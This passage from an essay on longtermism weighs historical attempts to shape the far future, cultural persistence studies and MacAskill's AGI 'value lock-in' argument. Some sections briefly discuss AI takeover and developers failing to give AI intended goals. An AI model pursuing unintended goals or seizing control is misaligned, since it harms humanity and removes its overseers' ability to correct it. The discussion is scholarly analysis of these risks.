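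Much of the disagreement was about which attempts to count. The blogger wanted to count only people who explicitly directed their actions towards far future generations. This excludes most reformers who had urgent reasons of their own, including Lincoln and Kennedy. A reader replied that a longtermist may think the best way to help the future is to solve the dangerous problems of the present. The right comparison would then be with people who tried to help future generations by dealing with the problems of their day. That group includes many successes, but it is so broad that it would be hard to say who is outside it. Communism is also hard to classify. Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, replied to the essay that most revolutionaries expected benefits within a generation or two, while another reader pointed to the communists' theory of where history as a whole was heading.

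The right reference class depends on what a longtermist today proposes to do. Piper notes that most longtermists she knows work on technologies they fear could kill everyone within a century. They can learn little from Franklin's trust, which is more relevant to someone who wants to set up a fund for the year 2300. The religions and revolutions matter most to someone who hopes, as MacAskill does, to improve later generations' values. One commenter argued that no comparison applies, because effective altruists have better methods, such as calibrated forecasting and randomised trials, than earlier movements had. These are real advantages, but Marxists also believed they had a science of history that their predecessors lacked.

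### What fifty failures would show

Wiblin mainly replied that we should expect a poor record even if the attempts were worth making. Analyses of perpetual foundations typically assume that more than 90%, perhaps 99%, will achieve next to nothing, and that the rare success will make up for the rest, as with business start-ups. He also thinks very few people have tried to shape the long-run future. He agrees that more than 99% of improvements to the world have come from people with shorter-term aims, but guesses that those people also account for more than 99.9% of the effort. If the exact figures were 99% and 99.9%, the remaining 0.1% of effort would have produced 1% of the improvement, ten times its share. Both percentages are impressions, and small changes in either would reverse the conclusion.

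To see how far this reply goes, suppose that somebody finds fifty independent attempts to shape the far future, that all of them failed, and that each had the same chance *p* of succeeding. The probability of fifty failures is (1 − *p*)^50. Suppose also that one success would be worth 1,000 times the cost of an attempt.

| Chance of success per attempt | Probability of fifty straight failures | Expected return on an attempt |
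|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.5% | 100 times its cost |
| 1 in 100 | 60% | 10 times its cost |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | Equal to its cost |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.5% | A tenth of its cost |

Fifty failures all but rule out a success rate of 1 in 10, but they hardly distinguish between lower rates. Someone who at first thought 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 equally likely would afterwards put them at 39% and 61%. That is a small shift, and the difference matters because the attempts are well worth making at 1 in 100 but only break even at 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were 1 in 100, a run of about 300 straight failures would have a 5% chance of happening. If it were 1 in 1,000, the run would have to be about 3,000 long. Nobody has a list of even fifty comparable attempts. The reader who offered the three counterexamples conceded that neither those examples nor the blogger's cases support a base rate, because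 nobody had seriously tried to find a representative sample. The blogger suggested scoring political parties' manifestos for their attention to the long term and then rating the parties' success in office, but was unsure that it would work.

So the blogger's record doesn't by itself show whether trying is worthwhile. It is evidence against the view that deliberate attempts to shape the distant future work most of the time, or even one time in ten. Wiblin's defence also has a weakness, because a worthless strategy would produce the same run of failures as a good long shot. One commenter objected that supporters of perpetual foundations can't yet point to a success that made up for the failures, as start-up investors can. Until they can, the case for trying has to rest on a reason to expect a particular plan to work.

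### Do cultural traits persist for centuries?

Economists can study lasting effects without starting from famous successes. They compare places that an event affected to different degrees and look for differences centuries later, so places where the effect faded count as much as places where it lasted. Striking results are still more likely to be published, which reintroduces some of the selection bias. The events studied are things like slave raids and the adoption of the plough, which nobody undertook to shape the attitudes of distant descendants, so the studies are evidence about whether effects last, not about whether people can foresee them.

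In *Persistence* (2021), Jaime Sevilla reviewed seven of the best-known papers on the subject, re-running an analysis from each where he could get the data. A paper on the African slave trade by Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon comes close to the three-stage study he considers ideal. First, they compared how heavily slavers had raided the homelands of different ethnic groups between 1400 and 1900 with how much members of those groups trusted other people in 2005. An increase of one standard deviation in raiding went with a fall of 0.19 standard deviations in trust. A third factor might have caused both, so they then used distance from the coast to estimate the effect, reasoning that slavers took more people from places near the sea and that distance should not affect trust today in any other way. This gave an effect of 0.10. Finally, they separated the history of people's ancestors from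 the history of the place where they now live, and found that ancestry still mattered.

Sevilla pooled the papers and got an average correlation of 0.28. The few that could test for causes gave an average causal effect of 0.11, which accounts for only about 1% of the variation in an outcome. He calls both averages naive. The causal one depends largely on two estimates, one of which he produced himself from another paper's data. Only two of the seven papers met his standard for showing that parents had passed a trait on to their children: the study of mistrust, and one linking long exposure to the medieval Western Church with individualism today. He could not rule out genetic transmission in either case.

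Conley and Kelly (2024) are harsher in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*. Neighbouring places resemble each other, which can produce misleading correlations. In Italy, for example, many things vary from north to south, so almost any two of them will be correlated whether or not one caused the other. Neighbouring towns also don't provide independent evidence, so fifty similar towns may be worth only a few observations. In repeated simulations, Conley and Kelly placed 250 imaginary towns on a map and gave each town two unrelated values, with nearby towns getting similar ones. A standard test found a significant link between the two values in 38% of the simulations, when it should have found one in about 5%.

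They then re-ran a leading result from each of thirty published studies, controlling for geographical trends and treating large regions, not single towns, as the units of evidence. Most of the original p-values (the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no effect) were around 0.001 or lower. After the corrections, two results were significant at the 5% level and four at the 10% level, including those two. If none of the thirty effects existed, chance alone would produce one or two at 5% and three at 10%.

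Five of the thirty studies are also among Sevilla's seven. The table shows his correlations beside Conley and Kelly's corrected p-values. For some papers, they tested a different result than he did.

| Past condition and later outcome | Period | Correlation | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slave exports and national income in Africa | 1400–1900 to 2000 | −0.49 | 0.24 |
| Slave raiding and trust in Africa | 1400–1900 to 2005 | −0.19 | 0.58 |
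| Ancestors' use of the plough and women's employment | 1800–1950 to 2000 | −0.32 | 0.18 |
| Years under the Western Church and individualism | 500–1500 to 2014 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Attacks on Jews during the Black Death and antisemitic violence in Germany | 1348–50 to 1920–45 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Medieval ports and Hindu–Muslim conflict in South Asia | 700–1700 to 1850–1950 | −0.17 | Not tested |
| Medieval self-rule in Italian cities and medals for resisting fascism | 1176 to 1943–45 | 0.37 | Not tested |

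The two studies that had most impressed Sevilla are among those that lose their statistical significance. The effects could still be real, because the corrected test will miss many real effects when there are so few independent regions. Conley and Kelly conclude that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand". In his survey *Persistence*, Voth (2020), who co-wrote the Black Death study, accepts that misattribution and selective testing are common in this field but still concludes that persistence is real.

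Some large shocks have had surprisingly small lasting effects. Thorstad cites research on the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam that found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least heavily bombed areas about half a century later. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Thorstad infers that most actions have no large persistent effect. The evidence is good for physical destruction, but people can rebuild a city from plans and memory, and it isn't obvious that a displaced set of values would come back in the same way.

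Rose Hadshar, a researcher who commented on Sevilla's findings, doubted that such studies capture what matters. They link one narrow, measurable feature of the past to another in the present, and most of what is important about values is hard to measure. She pointed out that religions have lasted for millennia, and she expected that she would see the world quite differently if all her ancestors had been Chinese. Sevilla granted that Christmas is clearly a custom handed down over centuries. But he suspected that families pass on labels better than behaviour, citing research on twins in which upbringing strongly affected which religion people said they belonged to but had little effect on how religious they were.

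The method also misses the most successful changes. Broadstreet's *The Persistence of Historical Persistence* defines persistence as causal effects that last a decade or more and explain differences *between places*. If every country rejected slavery equally firmly because of what happened in Britain in 1787, a study of this kind would find no effect, because no difference between countries would remain. Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, gives another reason for caution, arguing that a culture is a system of interdependent beliefs, practices and artefacts, not a collection of separate traits. On that view, a single trait could disappear while the system that produced it survived, or persist after the rest had changed. Hadshar's objection is therefore a good reason not to treat 0.11 as an upper limit on cultural influence, but it doesn't supply a higher number. A religion,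 like Confucianism, can also keep its name while much of its teaching changes.

For a longtermist, the most important unknown is how fast such effects fade. Sevilla found no relation between the length of time a study covered and the size of its effect, but he had only seven very different studies to compare. An effect that halved every 500 years would still have 44% of its strength after 600 years, and an economist could easily mistake it for a permanent one. After 10,000 years, about a millionth of it would be left.

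## Value lock-in: could AI make this century different?

MacAskill's main reply to the track-record objection is to deny its fourth premise, that nothing relevant is different now. A longtermist can give this reply and still admit that almost nobody has steered the distant future. MacAskill thinks values and institutions are often easy to change when they are young and hard to change later, a pattern he calls "early plasticity, later rigidity". He also thinks AI could soon make them rigid for far longer than anything has before.

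MacAskill compares today's world to China in the age of the Hundred Schools, when many moral outlooks competed and none had yet won. In a passage Schliesser quotes, he says that writing let ideas influence society for thousands of years and that AI could let them do so for millions. People can copy software exactly and move it to new machines, so an AGI would not have to age or die. Someone could build AGI agents that share their goals, write a goal into an AGI directly, or perhaps upload their own mind to a computer. If those who held one set of values then became strong enough to suppress all rivals, their values might last as long as civilisation. MacAskill calls this value lock-in.

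Aron Vallinder's chapter *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution*, in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), helps explain why this matters so much for values. Customs and values compete, much as genes do. A reform lasts only if it can hold its own against rivals, but one with a large competitive advantage would probably have arisen eventually anyway. That makes it hard for a reform to be both highly persistent and highly contingent. Lock-in would remove this difficulty by ending the competition.

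Lock-in would also shorten the forecast a longtermist has to make. In his 2019 talk, Tarsney imagined a lock-in 50 years away that determines what the world will be like in a million years. Anyone who can influence that event can influence that distant future while predicting only the next 50 years. That is still longer than the 25 years over which forecasters have shown some skill, but not hopelessly longer.

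### How long does a change last?

Suppose a change has the same small chance *r* of being undone every year. Its chance of surviving *t* years is then e^(−*rt*), and it lasts 1/*r* years on average. If *r* is 2 in 10,000, the average is 5,000 years, and the chance of lasting a million years is about 1 in 10^87. For an average of a million years, *r* has to be one in a million, which is 200 times lower. Two thousand years of Confucianism would not be unusual at the higher rate, so even one of history's most durable doctrines is little evidence for the lower one.

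The lock-in claim is that *r* will fall. Take a reform with a 1% chance of reversal each year, which would last 100 years on average without lock-in. Suppose that a lock-in comes in 50 years and lowers *r* to one in a million. The reform has a 61% chance of surviving until then, and if it does, it lasts another million years on average. Its expected duration rises to about 607,000 years. If the lock-in has only a 10% chance of happening, the expected duration is still about 61,000 years. This assumes that a lock-in would preserve whatever reforms were in force then, though the people who brought it about might prefer to discard them.

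### Tarsney's thresholds

How low *r* has to be depends on what is at stake. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) compares two ways of spending $1 million. One is to fund public health programmes in poor countries, which would give people about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. The other is to reduce the risk of human extinction, counting only the benefits more than a thousand years away. In Tarsney's model, *r* covers two kinds of event that would stop the money from making a difference. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the money had helped to save, or a new civilisation could arise where humanity had died out.

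If humanity never leaves the Earth, the calculation is short. Tarsney assumed, deliberately erring on the low side, that all of humanity working on nothing else for a thousand years could raise its chance of surviving that long by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10^−14. He valued civilisation at 6 billion years of healthy life per year, roughly its present level. The expected benefit is therefore about

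2 × 10^−14 × 6 billion / *r* = 0.00012 / *r* years of healthy life

This exceeds 10,000 only if *r* is below 0.000000012, which means an average duration of more than 80 million years.

If people start to settle other stars a thousand years from now, spreading at a tenth of the speed of light, the threshold is much easier to meet, at 0.000135 per year, or an average duration of about 7,400 years. The number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time, so a civilisation that lasts ten times as long can produce up to 10,000 times as much value. The published threshold is about a third lower than the figure of about 2 in 10,000 that Tarsney gave in his 2019 talk.

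The thresholds depend heavily on his other guesses. If $1 million buys a one-in-ten-billion reduction in risk and the future solar system holds 100 times as much value as the Earth does today, the threshold without space settlement rises to 0.006, half a million times higher than before. Tarsney also considered uncertainty about space settlement and *r*. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of space settlement, and a 1-in-1,000 chance that *r* would then be one in a million or less, the extinction spending is at least 47 times as good as the health spending. But nearly all of that value comes from a one-in-a-million scenario, and he is uneasy about letting such small probabilities decide what people should do.

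As in 2019, he expects reforms of values and institutions to be easier to undo, so *r* would be higher for them. He adds that later generations can make up for a failed reform. For a reform to matter in the far future, both success and failure have to last, and it is hard to see why either would without some kind of lock-in.

### MacAskill's case in 2025

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay MacAskill wrote for the research organisation Forethought, is his fullest argument that *r* will fall. He sets three conditions for an effect to avoid washing out. It must be path-dependent, meaning it could easily not have happened. It must last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime. And it must predictably change how good we should expect the distant future to be. The first two conditions correspond to contingency and persistence in the formula from his 2022 book. The third combines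 significance, also in that formula, with foresight, which the formula left out.

MacAskill answers the washing-out objection by arguing that constant change in the past does not show that change will continue. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always settles in one slot. Rulers have failed to control the future for particular reasons, and he thinks technology or politics could remove each of those reasons.

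| Why plans for the future have failed | What might prevent this |
|---|---|
| Institutions drift from their founders' aims | An AGI enforces a constitution indefinitely |
| Rulers die | Digital minds, or medicine that stops ageing |
| New generations form their own values | People design the preferences of AI systems, and perhaps of their children |
| People change their minds | People alter their own brains or code to fix a belief for good |
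| Inventions, disasters and mistakes upset plans | Few inventions remain to be made, and AI makes prediction easier |
| Rivals compete for power | One state, alliance or dictator dominates the world |
| Conquerors redraw borders | Defence becomes far easier than attack, perhaps between star systems |

He describes the first of these in the most detail. A dominant power trains an AGI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it, then makes sure all military and police robots obey the AGI. The power stores copies of the AGI in several places so that no single disaster could destroy them all. As later versions learn and change, it reloads the original to check that their goals haven't changed. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

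A regime would not need all this technology from the start. If its leaders could secure power for 10 years, they might use that time to secure the next 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". He suggests that even the American founders might turn out to have shaped the very distant future, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds liberal values into AGI-enforced institutions. Their influence would then have lasted, but this would be poor evidence that they could foresee it, since nobody in 1787 had reason to expect AGI.

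MacAskill is not certain that any of this will happen. He estimates that events this century will reduce the variance in the future's value by about a third, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Following Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, he defines lock-in as any event that greatly narrows the range of likely long-run outcomes, rather than as a state that never changes. On this definition, lock-in can happen without anyone intending the result.

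### Is this century special?

Plant suspects special pleading and asks whether people don't always think their own time is special. MacAskill's *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), which Plant cites against him, contains a good example. The adviser Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer his rivals because "this is the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin did conquer them, and its empire collapsed about fifteen years later.

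In that paper MacAskill argues that we are probably not among the most influential people who will ever live. If 100 trillion people are to come, the chance that any one person is among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. Raising that to 1 in 10 would take evidence favouring the claim by a factor of about 10 million, whereas a randomised trial with a p-value of 0.05 provides a factor of about 3. He thinks informal arguments for such a surprising conclusion are more likely to contain a mistake than to be right. He adds that influence has grown with knowledge, so someone in 1600 who wanted to do good would have done better to pass their money on to us, and we might do better to pass ours on to our successors.

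Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, criticises both arguments and finds MacAskill's definition of influence ambiguous. MacAskill's paper also gives Plant less support than he suggests, because MacAskill was asking whether altruists should spend now or invest for later, not whether anyone can shape the future. MacAskill accepted that the present is unusual at least in its fast economic growth, which must be brief. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10^19 times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. He concluded that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years.

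Still, the 2020 paper and the 2025 essay are in tension. If events this century settle a third of the uncertainty about all future value, hardly any other time could be much more decisive. MacAskill needs to explain why the evidence that the present is so decisive is now much stronger than the evidence he found inadequate in 2020.

Special pleading means claiming an exception without a relevant reason, and MacAskill does give reasons. Ageing, succession and conquest have been major causes of change, and a technology that removed them would be a relevant difference. But most of his evidence is predictions about machines nobody has built. It is much weaker than the evidence that an asteroid on a known path will hit the Earth.

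### Would an AGI keep its values?

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that MacAskill's book conflates two processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and forbids change. In the other, nobody takes over, but long competition eventually makes the fittest values the most common. The difference matters for the track-record objection because values that win a long competition might win no matter what anyone does today.

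Hanson also denies that immortality makes values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age as people do, but it still decays, and programmers keep changing it. He also doesn't think immortality leads to a takeover, since many immortal beings could keep competing with one another. He thinks MacAskill's story depends on a single AI very quickly getting far ahead of everyone else, which he considers unlikely.

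The Forethought essay answers part of this. No firm can revive its founders to check on its managers, but a regime with a stored AGI could do something close to that. The original AGI would still have to apply an old constitution to circumstances its authors never imagined. Tarsney made a broader point about unknown unknowns in 2019. Error-correcting codes might protect an AI's goals from mutation, but he suspected that any model predicting stability over trillions of years was missing something fundamental.

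Schliesser objects that MacAskill treats technology as the cause of lock-in and neglects institutions. Writing led to an explosion of new ideas rather than fixing one set in place, and people with opposing aims can use the same technology. He also finds no measure in the book of how plastic the present is, and notes that MacAskill elsewhere describes a homogeneous global culture, which seems inconsistent with comparing the present to molten glass. Finally, MacAskill relies on a paper premised on most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set up a lasting AGI institution. Schliesser considers it utopian to expect such an agreement while climate change puts the great powers under growing stress.

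MacAskill has since described routes that need no such agreement, including domination by one country. But this supports Schliesser's main point. The same AGI could entrench one ideology or help many flourish, depending on who controls it and what limits they face. A forecast of lock-in is therefore partly a political forecast, and experts have found such forecasts hard even a few years ahead.

### Causing a lock-in and choosing a good one

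Someone who could cause a lock-in might still be unable to choose a good one. Suppose an action will make the locked-in future either better or worse by the same amount. If the chance of making it better is 50%, the expected benefit is zero, however long the lock-in lasts. If the chance is 51%, the expected benefit is 2% of what a guaranteed improvement would be worth. Over a million years that could still be enormous, but we would need a reason to think the chance is 51% rather than 49%.

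Tarsney separates the worry that people lack the power to improve the far future from the worry that they lack the knowledge. He thinks the lack of knowledge is much more serious. A person who knew the chances of every outcome could, for instance, write a book of instructions for the world's leaders, with enough correct predictions and new theorems to convince them. Lock-in mainly addresses the worry about power.

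Vallinder thinks that most human success comes from accumulated trial and error, not from clever design, which gives us a reason to doubt our knowledge. In 1860 a party of European explorers ran out of food in the Australian interior, and local Aboriginal people gave them bread made from a plant called nardoo. The explorers later ground the seeds and baked their own bread, but they grew weaker and some of them starved. Nardoo is indigestible and mildly toxic without elaborate preparation, which people had worked out over many generations. A lock-in would stop this trial and error, and even an arrangement that is ideal today might not suit later conditions. We also find some of the values of almost every past era horrifying, and our descendants will probably think the same of some of ours.

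MacAskill therefore wants to lock in only what prevents worse lock-ins and leaves room for improvement, such as free speech, fairly free migration and rules against any one country dominating the world. He acknowledges the "lock-in paradox" that people must lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in. Hanson replies that any central power strong enough to limit competition between nations could end up imposing its own values. So even the cautious policy depends on predicting how powerful institutions will behave.

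The worst outcomes are much easier to judge than which of several ordinary governments should lead, or which present values deserve to last. MacAskill expects people who seize absolute power to be more sadistic and psychopathic than average, and nearly everyone would agree that it is better to keep such a person from ruling the world forever.

AGI may be only a couple of decades away. In the 2025 Forethought essay, MacAskill cited forecasts from the site Metaculus that gave AGI, on one definition, a 77% chance of arriving by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100.

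If advanced AI arrived early, people would not have to forecast as far ahead, but that would not show that anyone can steer the result. They would have less time to learn what helps, and governments and companies with other aims would be trying to shape the same events. MacAskill observed in 2020 that rapid technological change makes reliable long-term plans harder or even impossible. Longtermists also disagree about what is most likely to go wrong. In her review of *What We Owe the Future*, Piper says that MacAskill worries mostly about AI that faithfully pursues bad human goals, while she thinks developers are more likely to fail to give AI the goals they intend. Better human values would help with the problem that worries MacAskill but would do little about the one Piper thinks more likely.

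### Preventing extinction

Piper's preferred reply to the objection is that longtermists can work to prevent extinction, which does not require values to last. For example, they can develop better protective equipment or monitor wastewater for new pathogens. They need to look only decades ahead, because extinction is permanent. Vallinder agrees that this work largely avoids the problem of cultural competition.

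Thorstad accepts the argument in at least one case, the US survey of large asteroids. Scientists have evidence from past impacts, good physical models and a long record of accurate astronomical predictions. He assumes that an asteroid more than a kilometre across hits the Earth once every 600,000 years, that an undetected impact has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, and that at least 10^13 people are still to come. In the 2021 version of his paper, he estimates that the survey cost about $7 per expected life saved.

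That figure seems to leave out the 1-in-6,000 chance of an impact. With it included, a century of protection saves about 1,670 expected lives for $70 million, or about $42,000 per life, while the best health charities can save a life for several thousand dollars. With ten times as many future people, the survey's cost per life is similar to the charities', and with a thousand times as many it is $42. So being able to foresee decades ahead is enough to show that the survey reduces the risk, but not that it is a better use of money than a health charity. That comparison also depends on how long humanity will last afterwards, and therefore on *r*. Thorstad notes that if the risk of extinction stays high, preventing one catastrophe may not have a lasting effect.

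He also stresses that the asteroid case is unusual. Nobody has comparable physical models or records for engineered pandemics or hostile AI, the risks that worry most longtermists. The argument for working on these risks therefore relies more on judgement, but it can still be strong because they may be far more probable than an asteroid impact.

MacAskill adds that extinction may be less final than it seems. He thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would one day settle our part of the universe. If those civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing human extinction is worth perhaps 75% less than it first appears. An AI takeover might not leave the universe empty either, because the AI systems could build their own civilisation. A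 longtermist who calls that a loss for the far future has to judge that a human civilisation would be better than an AI one, which means predicting the quality of the future as well as its length.
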